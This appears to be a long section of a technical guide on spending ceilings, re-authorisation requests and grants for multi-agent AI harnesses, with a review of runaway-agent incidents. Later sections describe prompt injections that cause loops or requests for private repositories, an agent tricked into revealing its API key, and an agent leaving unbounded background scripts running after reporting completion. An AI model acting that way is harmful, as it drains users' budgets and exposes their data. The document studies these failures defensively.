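The customer gets involved only when the account is nearly empty. The server then marks the next quota as the last one and specifies what the equipment should do when it runs out: end the service, redirect the customer to a place to top up, or restrict access to a few permitted services. For an agent, the equivalents would be stopping, asking the user to raise the ceiling, and allowing only the final report.

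The standard leaves it to the equipment to send each request well before the old quota runs out, so that the service isn't interrupted. Avoiding an interruption is much harder when a person has to answer, and some kind of pause is usually unavoidable. Sixteen auditors that each cost 10 cents a minute spend $1.60 a minute together. If the user takes ten minutes to reply, the request would have to go out with $16 left, when the audit has spent only $4.

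### When to ask

Suppose the harness updates its forecast after each group of files. The first 12 files cost 40 cents each, as planned, so the forecast stays at $16. The next 12 are longer and average 85 cents, which brings spending to $15 with 16 files left. The forecast is now $25 if the harness applies the average cost so far to the remaining files, or $31 if it accounts for their length.

| Trigger | When it fires in this audit | Main weakness |
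|---|---|---|
| Money gone | At $20 | Leaves nothing to finish with |
| Fixed share spent, such as 75% | At $15 | Fires even when the job is on track |
| Forecast above the ceiling | At $15 | Only as good as the forecast |
| Change of scope | When an agent proposes work outside the plan | Misses ordinary overruns |

A trigger set at a fixed share of the budget is easy to build because it needs no forecast. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a system that notifies the model each time it uses another 10% of its budget and at 90% tells it to finish. But an audit that is going well also passes $15, after about 37 files, so a trigger at 75% would interrupt the user even when no decision is needed.

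The forecast trigger should compare the ceiling with the central forecast, not with the forecast's upper bound. In the earlier example, the 80% upper bound for a $16 audit was $20.80, so a trigger based on that bound would fire before the first auditor had started.

When a forecast exceeds the ceiling, the agent can first look for a cheaper plan, and the harness needs to involve the user only if no acceptable plan fits. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that predicts which tools an agent's plan will use and sends the plan back if it looks too expensive. The agent receives a price, a chance of success and an expected cost for each predicted call. In one example, a tool costs 38 units and has a 35% chance of working. The agent would need almost three attempts on average, so the expected cost is about 109 units. A second tool costs 11 units and nearly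 always works.

Changes of scope need their own trigger for re-authorisation because they can matter even when plenty of money is left. Examples include adding files to the audit, starting 30 helpers to test a login flaw, and switching to a more expensive model. Similarly, if something happens during a phone network session that could change the price, the equipment should send a new request even if the customer hasn't used up the quota. 3GPP's *Diameter charging applications*, a standard for mobile networks, also requires the equipment to report the reason for the new request.

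An agent should be able to request re-authorisation through a tool when it finds that the job is bigger than expected. In *Concordat*, the model can request a human step, but only an approval function supplied by the application can decide the outcome. The harness shouldn't rely on the agent to ask, though, because models tend to underestimate what they still need.

### What the last $5 can buy

If the harness pauses at $15, it has 24 finished reports and hasn't started the other 16 files. Holding back $1 for the final report leaves $4, which pays for four to six more audits, and the user can choose the most important files. Claude Haiku 5.5, which is much cheaper than Opus 5.5, could skim all 16 files for about 50 cents, leaving enough for full audits of the three that look worst. The user could also stop with a report on 24 files, for $16 in total, or raise the ceiling.

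Now suppose the harness starts all 16 auditors together and stops only when the money runs out. The remaining $5 gives each auditor 31 cents, less than a third of the dollar it may need, so probably none finishes. No money is left for the final report either. The user can save the unfinished work only by raising the ceiling, and the pause has made that more expensive. If each auditor has 30,000 tokens of context and its cache expires while the user decides, restoring all 16 costs about $2.30.

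### Writing the request

A useful request for more resources states how much has been used so far, what work has been done, and a forecast range for further use. It also lists what each additional amount would make possible, which options would use less, and what would happen if the request were refused.

The US Congress requires a similar list from the Department of Defense. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, the department must rejustify any large weapons project whose cost has grown past a critical threshold. The U.S. Code requires it to find the root cause of the growth and estimate the cost of finishing the project as planned, the cost with reduced requirements, and the rough cost of alternatives. It must also assess which other projects would lose funding. An agent could easily leave this last item out of its request, even though an extra $12 for one audit may come from the same monthly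 budget as other people's work.

A request from the audit could read as follows.

> The harness has paused the security audit and needs a decision by 15:30.
>
> The audit has spent $15.00 of its $20.00 ceiling. Auditors have finished 24 of the 40 files, haven't started the other 16, and have reported three possible flaws.
>
> The original estimate was $16. Auditing all 40 files will probably cost $26 to $32, including $1 for the final report. The second 12 files cost twice as much as the first 12 because they were longer. The remaining files are longer still, so the higher figure is more likely.
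>
> You can:
>
> - Stop now, for a total of $16. The report will cover 24 files.
> - Keep the $20 ceiling. This pays for four to six more files, and you can choose which ones.
> - Add $4, for a total of up to $24. This pays for eight to 12 more files, or for all 16 if the auditors switch to Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model that may miss more.
> - Add $8, for a total of up to $28. This pays for 12 to 16 more files.
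> - Add $12, for a total of up to $32. This should pay for all 16.
>
> Any increase will come out of the team's monthly budget, which has $140 left.
>
> If you refuse an increase or don't answer, the ceiling stays at $20. The auditors will start with the files that handle logins and payments, and the report will list the 10 to 12 files they didn't read. Auditing those later as a new job would cost about 50 cents extra to set up.

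As with cost estimates, the figures should come from the harness, not the agent. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) recommends much the same for agents that request wider permissions. It recommends basing the explanation for a request on facts that trusted software holds, such as the task and the resources requested, because a planted instruction could control the agent's own explanation.

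A request for more resources should also let the agent report that more won't help. When Lin and colleagues asked models to estimate how much more they would use, the models could give a range or answer "impossible". An auditing agent that can't open an encrypted file should recommend stopping instead of estimating how much more it needs.

Products offer much less than this. In *How to put a budget on an agent*, a blog post from the software vendor Archestra, Chi recommends that a run stop at its cap, keep its partial output and offer to continue. The sample error message contains the $2.00 limit, the $2.04 spent, a reference to the saved output and advice to try a smaller task or contact an administrator, but no forecast or priced options. Archestra's own software has limits for teams and whole organisations, while Chi presents the per-run cap as a recommended pattern. Other systems only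 stop, such as one Khan describes that returns the web's standard "payment required" error when an agent's wallet is empty.

### What a grant should fix

If the user approves up to $8 more, a well-defined grant would restrict the money to auditing the 16 listed files in this run and expire at 17:00 today. The harness could apply the grant only once, and auditors could spend the money but not use it to start helpers.

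The requested increase should be a specific amount, so that approving it never removes the ceiling. If the audit finishes with $2 left, the money should go back to the user. Otherwise the orchestrator could spend it on something the user never considered.

Tying the money to a task is harder to enforce, because the ledger has to record what each dollar is for. Parkinson and colleagues propose this for their permission budgets. When an owner approves a request, the software adds a top-up that the agent can spend only on the approved resources, in the same session and task. The top-up expires when the approved access does. An expiry time also stops anyone from resuming the audit a week later with money approved for an older version of the code.

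Muruaga's approval tokens work only once, but a spending grant also needs a rule for work that fails and starts again. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a proposed defence against attacks that make agents waste resources, gives each piece of work its ordinary allowance at most once. Retrying, restarting, replanning or taking a new identity doesn't renew the allowance. Without such a rule, an auditor that crashed after spending its dollar could return as a new agent and receive another dollar.

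A one-off increase shouldn't change the limit for later jobs. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may authorise what, gives the example of an agent with standing limits of $5,000 and $25,000 that proposes a $50,000 payment. The payment needs approval from the person who set the limits and from a second approver. After they approve it, the original limits still apply to the agent's next proposal.

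In the audit, the grant has to reach the sub-agents because they do the work. Each share must stay within what the orchestrator received, and the harness has to decide how to handle a request that exceeds that amount. *L3M* refuses such a request instead of reducing it to fit. That makes sense for work that is useful only when complete, such as tracing a suspicious function, where an auditor with half the money it needs may return half a trace. But a partial grant works well for a list of files, which is easy to divide.

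### Requests inside the tree

Most requests for more money shouldn't reach a person. A sub-agent that runs short can ask its parent, which draws on money it has held back. Only a request that would exceed the spending limit for the whole tree of agents needs to go to the user.

In the earlier example with three group leaders, the first group finished under budget and left $4.80 in the shared pool. If the other two leaders ask for $1.50 and $2.50, the pool can cover both with $0.80 left. The ceiling stays at $20, and nobody interrupts the user. But these transfers can hide a growing problem until the pool is empty, so the harness should update the forecast for the whole tree after each one.

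Suppose both leaders then run short again at about the same time, by $2.00 and $1.50. The pool holds 80 cents, so the total shortfall is $2.70. If the harness forwards the requests separately, the user sees one for $1.20 and then another for $1.50, and both look small. Waiting a minute and combining them shows the user the full amount and avoids promising the same money to both leaders.

Combining requests can also reveal a pattern. Parkinson and colleagues simulate an agent summarising issues in a public code repository. An instruction planted there makes the agent request access to the user's private repositories, one per minute. Its budget covers the first eight requests. The ninth goes to the owner, and the software adds the next 21 to it, so the owner sees one request for 22 private repositories in the middle of a simple summary. It is not yet known whether people would refuse this request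 more often than 22 separate prompts, and Parkinson and colleagues propose user studies to find out.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that make payments, takes the opposite approach. Every request for review goes to the human, and a parent agent can't approve one from its sub-agent. The human must also sign a certificate for each new sub-agent, which would mean 40 signatures for the audit. These rules protect against a hijacked parent that approves whatever its sub-agents want. That protection may be worth the trouble for payments to outsiders, but a parent that only moves money within a pool the user has already approved can waste no more than that pool.

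A parent agent can't always answer a sub-agent's request for more budget, because it may be blocked until the sub-agent returns a result. The sub-agent then has to return its partial work along with the request, or the harness has to apply a fixed rule, such as granting up to half of the sub-agent's original budget if enough remains in the pool.

### Pausing and resuming

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as a process in which the software pauses, saves the state of the work, registers a pending approval with a person or a more authorised agent, and resumes only when an answer arrives.

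Other agents in the tree that already have money reserved can finish the work it covers, since the user has approved that spending. Stopping an auditor just before its last call would save only about 3 cents, and letting its cache expire would cost 21 cents. The harness shouldn't start new agents while the request is pending, and it shouldn't use the money for the final report.

To avoid repeating work, the harness has to save each finished report as soon as it arrives, along with the list of unread files, the history of any unfinished auditor and the ledger. *Bounded Autonomy* similarly guards against losing information when one piece of work hands over to the next. If the necessary information doesn't fit in the hand-off, the software must reject the hand-off or raise an exception, and may not silently cut permissions, targets or unfinished duties. An audit that resumed with a shortened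 list of files would look complete even though some files had not been read.

The ledger must also survive a crash. *Agent libOS* keeps unresolved reservations on record so that they are available during recovery. Without them, the resumed audit would appear to have more money than it had.

A resumed job can receive the same grant twice. Suppose the user approves $8, the reply gets lost, and the harness sends the request again. If the approval system treats the second request as new, the ceiling rises by $16. In the phone standard, each request has a unique combination of session identifier and number, so the server can recognise duplicates. The new quota also starts where the last usage report ended, which prevents the server from charging for the same minute twice.

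Once a customer has topped up, the credit server can prompt the equipment to send a new request immediately, so the restrictions don't have to last until a timer expires. A harness should resume just as promptly, before more caches expire. It should also check whether anyone edited the 24 finished files during the pause, because edits may have made the saved findings out of date.

### When nobody answers

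If nobody answers in time, the harness should treat the request as refused, because the user may be asleep or may not have seen it. Suppose silence counted as approval after 30 minutes, and a faulty agent kept asking for $12. Over an eight-hour night it could collect 16 increases, or $192, on a job with a $20 ceiling.

In both precedents, the default is to stop if approval doesn't arrive in time. If the credit server doesn't respond before a timer runs out, the phone equipment ends the service, unless the operator has chosen to let it continue. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act, the secretary of defense must terminate a project with critical cost growth unless the secretary certifies it to Congress within 60 days.

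If an increase is refused, the audit can still read the most important files and write its report within the $20 already approved. Someone who wants the job finished by morning can also approve a conditional increase in advance, for example to $32 if the auditors have finished at least 20 files by the time they need the extra money. If they have finished fewer than 20, the audit doesn't get the last $12.

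### Small increases that add up

An agent can reach almost any total through a series of modest requests. Five increases of 20% raise a $20 ceiling to nearly $50. If each request shows only the latest ceiling, the user never sees an increase of more than 20%.

Congress found a similar loophole in the Nunn-McCurdy Act. The law originally measured cost growth against a project's current estimate, which the Defense Department could update. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, Congress added the original estimate as a second baseline in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2006, so that the department couldn't avoid a breach by resetting the estimate. A breach is now significant at 15% above the current estimate or 30% above the original one, and critical at 25% or 50%.

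The table applies those percentages to the audit's ceiling, with three increases of $4.

| New ceiling | Above the previous ceiling | Above the original $20 | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | 20% | 20% | Significant |
| $28 | 17% | 40% | Significant |
| $32 | 14% | 60% | Critical |

The last step looks like the smallest of the three when compared with the previous ceiling, and wouldn't count as a breach. Only a comparison with the original ceiling shows that the audit has passed the point where somebody should reconsider the whole job.

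After a critical breach, the law lets the project continue only if the secretary certifies that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do, and that it matters more than the projects that will lose funding. The department's cost-assessment director must also find the new estimate reasonable. If the project survives, the department generally has to restructure it, cancel its most recent approval and obtain a new one before signing further contracts. For the audit, the equivalent would be a new decision on the whole job once the ceiling passes $30, based on an estimate that the agent didn't produce.

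It is hard to tell how well the law works. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports 24 breaches in the ten years from 2012, or 2.4 a year, compared with about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997. Tighter budgets, better estimates and fewer new projects may explain much of the fall. The secretary can also continue a project despite a critical breach. *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, a campaign group's fact sheet, describes this as one of the law's main problems.

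Its other complaint is that the law reacts too late. John Tower, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in 1981 that the reports were like "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks". GAO, Congress's audit office, found that nearly 40% of breaches came after the decision to start production, when there are fewer ways to restructure a project. The military has since added an earlier warning, called a trip wire. This supports using a forecast trigger, since a threshold on money already spent would also come too late.

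The law also measures cost per unit, which can show that work is costing more than planned even when the total is within its ceiling. If the auditors spend $20 and finish only 20 files, the total is within the ceiling, but each file has cost $1 instead of 40 cents. Unit costs can also mislead, because they can rise when an order shrinks. When the department cut an order for small bombs from 24,000 to 12,600, the price of each bomb fell slightly, but the official unit cost rose by 17% because the fixed costs were spread over fewer bombs. Sensibly narrowing an audit could raise the cost per file in the same way, so a request should show both the total and the cost per file.

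Another remedy is to deduct more from an agent's permission budget when it makes repeated requests. Parkinson and colleagues multiply the deduction for each new permission by a factor that rises with every earlier request, including refused ones, and fades over time. With the settings in their example, one earlier request adds 25% to the deduction if it was made a moment ago and 12.5% if it was made half an hour ago. A burst of requests therefore soon exhausts the budget. Whether models would plan around these deductions is untested. The scheme would also penalise an honest agent whose first request failed because of a network error.

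### Sunk costs, first estimates and habit

A person who has already spent $15 may approve another $12 so that the first $15 isn't wasted. But that money is gone whatever they decide, and the 24 finished reports keep their value if the audit stops. The decision should depend on whether auditing the other 16 files is worth $10 to $16. To make this clear, the request can show the price of the remaining work alone and list what the user keeps if they refuse. The orchestrator can also finish files one at a time, so that stopping leaves at most one file partly read.

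Measuring every request against the original ceiling brings past spending back into the decision, which can give silly results if the rule is applied mechanically. If an audit with a $20 ceiling has cost $31 and the last file needs $1, it would make little sense to refuse because the total would be 60% over the ceiling. A large overrun is a good reason to distrust the estimate and review the job, but it doesn't show that the remaining work isn't worth its cost.

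The first estimate can also distort later decisions by acting as an anchor. A user who remembers $16 may reject $32 as too high even if similar audits normally cost that much. Listing the largest option first can make a user too willing to approve a smaller one, because $8 looks modest next to $12. Listing the cheapest option first and adding the cost of similar finished jobs should reduce both effects, though none of the works discussed here tests this on people approving agents' budgets. If the original estimate was plainly wrong, somebody should be able to replace it after a full review. The Nunn-McCurdy Act allows the original baseline to be replaced only after a critical breach.

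Approvers' habit of saying yes may be the hardest weakness to fix. Anthropic has reported two approval rates for permission prompts in Claude Code, the lower of which is 93%. If people approved requests for money at that rate, an agent that asked three times would have about an 80% chance of getting all three. A second approver with the same habits would raise the refusal rate for each request from 7% to 14% at most. Choosing among priced options might make people think more than a yes/no prompt does, but that is also untested.

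Limiting the number of requests may lose less information than expected. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) capped the optional questions that agents could put to a simulated user. Agents allowed one question packed more into it and obtained 1.7 pieces of information per session, compared with 2.1 without a cap. They mostly cut back on suggestions, and the share of requests that sought clarification rose from 76% to 94%. A harness could similarly allow one request for money per tree, which would force the orchestrator to work out the full amount before asking.

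A higher ceiling also means fewer requests. In the earlier records, 80% of audits cost no more than 1.3 times their forecast, so a $20 ceiling on a $16 forecast would lead to a request in slightly more than one audit in five. A team that runs 50 audits a month would get at least ten requests, enough for approval to become routine. Chi suggests setting the ceiling at three to five times the cost of a typical run, which would be $48 to $80 here. The team would then hardly ever get a request, but a runaway audit could spend 2.4 to 4 times as much as under the $20 ceiling before anyone had to decide whether to let it continue.

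## Recorded failures and the limits that would have stopped them

Most public accounts of runaway agents report little beyond the bill, but they often include enough detail to work out which limit would have stopped the agent and how soon.

### The accounting agent

The best-sourced large case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. According to Help Net Security's summary, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), an accounting agent got stuck in a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

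*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) adds details, also attributed to the Mandiant report. The agent was reconciling anomalies in a financial company's ledger when it came across a corrupted empty value. The tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the record instead of stopping.

The calls cost about $3.33 each, and the agent made at least four a second. Both figures are odd for a single agent calling a language model. At Opus 5.5 prices, $3.33 buys more than 800,000 uncached input tokens, and a call that size would take far longer than a quarter of a second. Either many calls ran in parallel, or much of the money went to another paid service. Neither account identifies the service, which matters because a limit that counted only model tokens could have missed most of the bill.

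A $20 ceiling that applied to all charges and reserved money before each call would have stopped the agent after about six calls, in less than two seconds. Even a $1,000 ceiling would have prevented 98% of the loss. A $500 monthly cap at the provider would have stopped it in about 36 seconds, assuming the provider recorded each charge immediately. Limits on delegation depth and the number of agents would not have helped if this was one agent repeating itself.

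Churchill also recommends a cap on the rate of calls, and a rule that an agent must stop and alert a person when it can't resolve an error. At the average price, a limit of three failed attempts would have ended the loop at a cost of about $10.

None of these measures would have fully protected the company's transactions. The agent could write directly to internal billing databases, according to Churchill, and six calls are enough to damage a record. An approval gate on those writes, or read-only access, would have dealt with that risk.

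### The $47,000 story

A much more famous case is harder to verify. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, by Data Party THU, is a first-person account of four agents, built with the developer toolkit LangChain, that got stuck in a conversation with each other for eleven days. The bill rose from $127 in the first week to $18,400 in the fourth, and reached $47,000 before the team shut the system down.

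Anhaia writes in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* that the story first appeared on Medium and that Tech Startups picked it up in November 2025. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who published the story.

The retellings disagree on basic facts. RapidFlow Automation describes two agents instead of four. *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days* (Carpenter, 2026) describes a retry loop instead of a conversation. Anhaia writes that the team learned of the problem from its monthly invoice, while TinyFish writes that the team watched the loop but had no way to stop it. Another version, with 23 sub-agents running for three days, matches none of these accounts and may be a different incident reported with the same figure.

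The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Spending $47,000 in eleven days averages about $30,000 a week, well above the $18,400 reported for week four. Either the weekly bill kept rising after week four, or the loop caused only part of the $47,000.

Goryachev (2026), in *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days*, calls the exchange "a real documented incident", but the evidence seems to be one engineer's account, and repeating it doesn't make the evidence stronger. The story is plausible, but it shouldn't be counted as several incidents or treated as a measured cost.

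If the loop did cost $47,000, it cost about $178 an hour, and a $20 ceiling would have stopped it in about seven minutes, provided the harness treated the whole conversation as one job. If every message started a new run with its own $20, the agents could have continued forever without any run reaching its ceiling. Caps on depth and the number of agents would not have stopped the loop, because the same few agents kept exchanging messages.

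freeCodeCamp repeats the story alongside another, in which Claude Code agents spent between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours in July 2025. A range that wide looks more like a guess than a bill.

Fortune (2026) reports a smaller case with a better source, an interview with Jenkins, a chief executive whose agent cost him about $1,000 in one weekend. Spread evenly over 48 hours, that is $21 an hour, so a $20 ceiling would have stopped the agent in the first hour. Jenkins described it as "cooking away", so it may have been doing useful work. In that case, the ceiling would have let him decide whether the work was worth $1,000.

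### Loops too cheap for a ceiling

Some loops run for days without reaching a spending ceiling. For Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of agents fail. The agents could use email, files and Discord. In one test, someone who didn't own the agents got two of them to keep answering each other. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost only $1.20 at Opus 5.5 prices even if all of them were output tokens.

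A limit on time or on the number of messages would have ended that exchange. So would a rule that only an agent's owner can start open-ended work.

Three other attempts to cause a loop had mixed results. In one, an agent watched its files for changes, found that nothing more was happening, and stopped after about three minutes. In another, two agents talked for six minutes before one ended the conversation. In the third, the agent started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the set-up was complete. When asked about doing the same for ten files, it correctly listed wasted resources among the problems, but it left the scripts running.

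Such scripts may use no model tokens, so a token ledger wouldn't record them. They also keep running after the agent has finished. An approval gate on background and scheduled jobs could catch them before they run, especially if the harness refused any job without an end date.

In the same experiments, about ten emails, each with an attachment of roughly 10 MB, used up the storage on the agents' mail server and put it out of action. A dollar ceiling wouldn't cover storage, so it needs its own quota, as does any other resource that can run out before the budget is spent.

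Watching the agents wasn't a reliable substitute for limits. The looping tests followed an incident in which an owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took one down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these failures can happen, so their results don't measure how often they happen.

### Attacks that use up a budget

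An attacker can cause a loop by planting instructions in something an agent will read. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which planted instructions caused endless loops of actions with a success rate above 80%. Current models may resist such instructions much better, as Anthropic's latest did in tests the company commissioned. However, those tests may not have included attempts to cause loops.

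A ceiling limits the cost of such an attack, but the attacker may only want to use up the budget. In the 40-file audit, one hostile file could make its auditor drain a shared budget, leaving no money for the other files. If each auditor had its own budget of 45 cents, the attack would waste 45 cents and spoil one audit. That is a good reason to give agents individual budgets even when a ceiling covers the whole tree. It is also risky for the harness to top up an auditor that has used far more than the others, since the extra money might go to the attacker's loop.

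### Stolen keys

The largest bills in these accounts come from theft. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an attacker who supplied stolen keys to a service that resells access to AI models. The attacker made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, or about $2,000 a minute.

Those calls never passed through the victim's harness, so a ceiling on a delegation tree couldn't have counted them. A $200,000 monthly cap at the provider would have taken effect after about an hour and a half, if the provider had kept its records up to date. Alerts may miss the early signs. One group tested its stolen keys with requests too small to trigger an alert. Gateways can also be targets, as in another case where the attacker exploited a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway.

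An agent can also give its key away. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that an attacker found an exposed agent dashboard at METR, an AI research organisation, and got the agent to reveal its provider key. The attacker used the key for about three weeks, consuming credits that METR valued at about $600,000. An agent has no key to reveal if the harness holds the key and makes the model calls itself.

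### Provider caps that act too late

When requests are made outside the harness, the provider's spending cap may be the only limit left, and it doesn't always hold. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes how an attacker used a forgotten key belonging to Jesse Davies, an Australian consultant, to make more than 60,000 requests. Davies had a budget of about $7 and a spending cap of $1,400, but his bill came to about $18,400, or 13 times the cap.

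A Google customer describes a similar delay in a forum post, *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*. A research agent looped for 92 hours and processed more than 26 million input tokens. The customer had expected the spend cap to take effect within ten minutes, but it took four days. The disputed sum was small, about €26, and the post gives only the customer's side.

Limits that depend on billing data generally act late. *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (Wiggers) reports that cloud billing runs roughly a day behind. It describes an agent that set up $6,531 of oversized infrastructure in 24 hours, so a cap based on the bill might not have acted until the money was spent. A ledger that counted only model calls would also have missed this spending.

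The InfoQ (2026) article instead recommends controls on the action, which can work before a price is available. A company can block expensive types of server and set alerts for when an agent tries to start one.

### How common these failures are

Wasted money makes up a fairly small share of reported damage. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security vendor Cyera, searched 7,246 public reports of AI incidents and found 188 cases in which an AI system harmed a company's production systems without an attacker. Among 137 incidents with real-world damage, 19 involved financial harm and 65 involved deleted data or code. The study's chart gives 10 and 69, but its categories add up to 138 rather than 137, so the figures in the text are probably correct.

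Halamish and Tokarev write that every case of financial harm involved an agent with no limit and no way to break a loop. Limits wouldn't necessarily have prevented all 19 cases, because some involved trading agents that lost their owners' capital, and a ceiling on running costs doesn't restrict what an agent does with a trading account. The sample also leaves out most cases in which a limit worked, since people rarely file an incident report about a job that stopped at $20.

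Even so, security practitioners have become more worried about cost. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its top ten risks for language model applications. The 2026 list ranks it sixth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. *淺談OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications-Unbounded Consumption*, a Chinese-language introduction by jj900314 (2026), describes it as a failure to limit computing power, tokens, time or cost, which lets one user or request consume a great deal. The 2026 entry also covers abuse of large contexts.

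The ranking reflects practitioners' concerns more than recorded incidents, because their votes carried 75% of the weight and a set of 6,639 incidents carried the other 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) attributes this entry's rise of four places to the practitioners. OWASP also has a separate list for agents, and its project leads refer readers to it for models that can call tools and act on their own.

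### Which limit catches which failure

The table applies to an agent cap that counts every agent the job starts, and a ceiling that covers the whole tree and reserves the maximum cost before each call. "Stops" means the limit ends the failure at a point set in advance. "Reduces" means the limit may act late or only in some cases. Entries marked (E) are based on a test or a recorded case, and the rest are inferred from how each limit works.

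| Failure | Depth limit | Agent cap | Ceiling | Approval | Provider cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop in one agent | Misses | Misses | Stops (E) | Reduces | Reduces (E) |
| Wide fan-out | Misses | Stops | Stops (E) | Reduces | Reduces |
| Deep chain | Stops | Stops | Stops | Reduces | Reduces |
| Costly single call | Misses | Misses | Stops | Reduces | Misses |
| Hostile input | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces (E) | Reduces |
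| Work outside the counted tree | Misses | Misses | Misses (E) | Reduces | Reduces (E) |

The evidence for using ceilings against loops and fan-out comes from Khan's tests, with limits of a few cents and no more than four sub-agents at once. The evidence for work outside the tree comes from Microsoft's test of two agents whose programs kept separate counts. The entries for provider caps rely on the two Google customers' accounts of what happened.

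Evidence supports approval only against dangerous commands and, from the tests of Codex's Auto-review, against hidden instructions. Those tests did not include attempts to run up a bill.

The ceiling can stop a costly single call only if the harness reserves budget for the call before making it. Ye and Tan's monitor checked only between calls, which let an agent overrun its budget. A loop that spends as little as the nine-day conversation did could get past all five limits, so a harness also needs a limit on how long a job may run.
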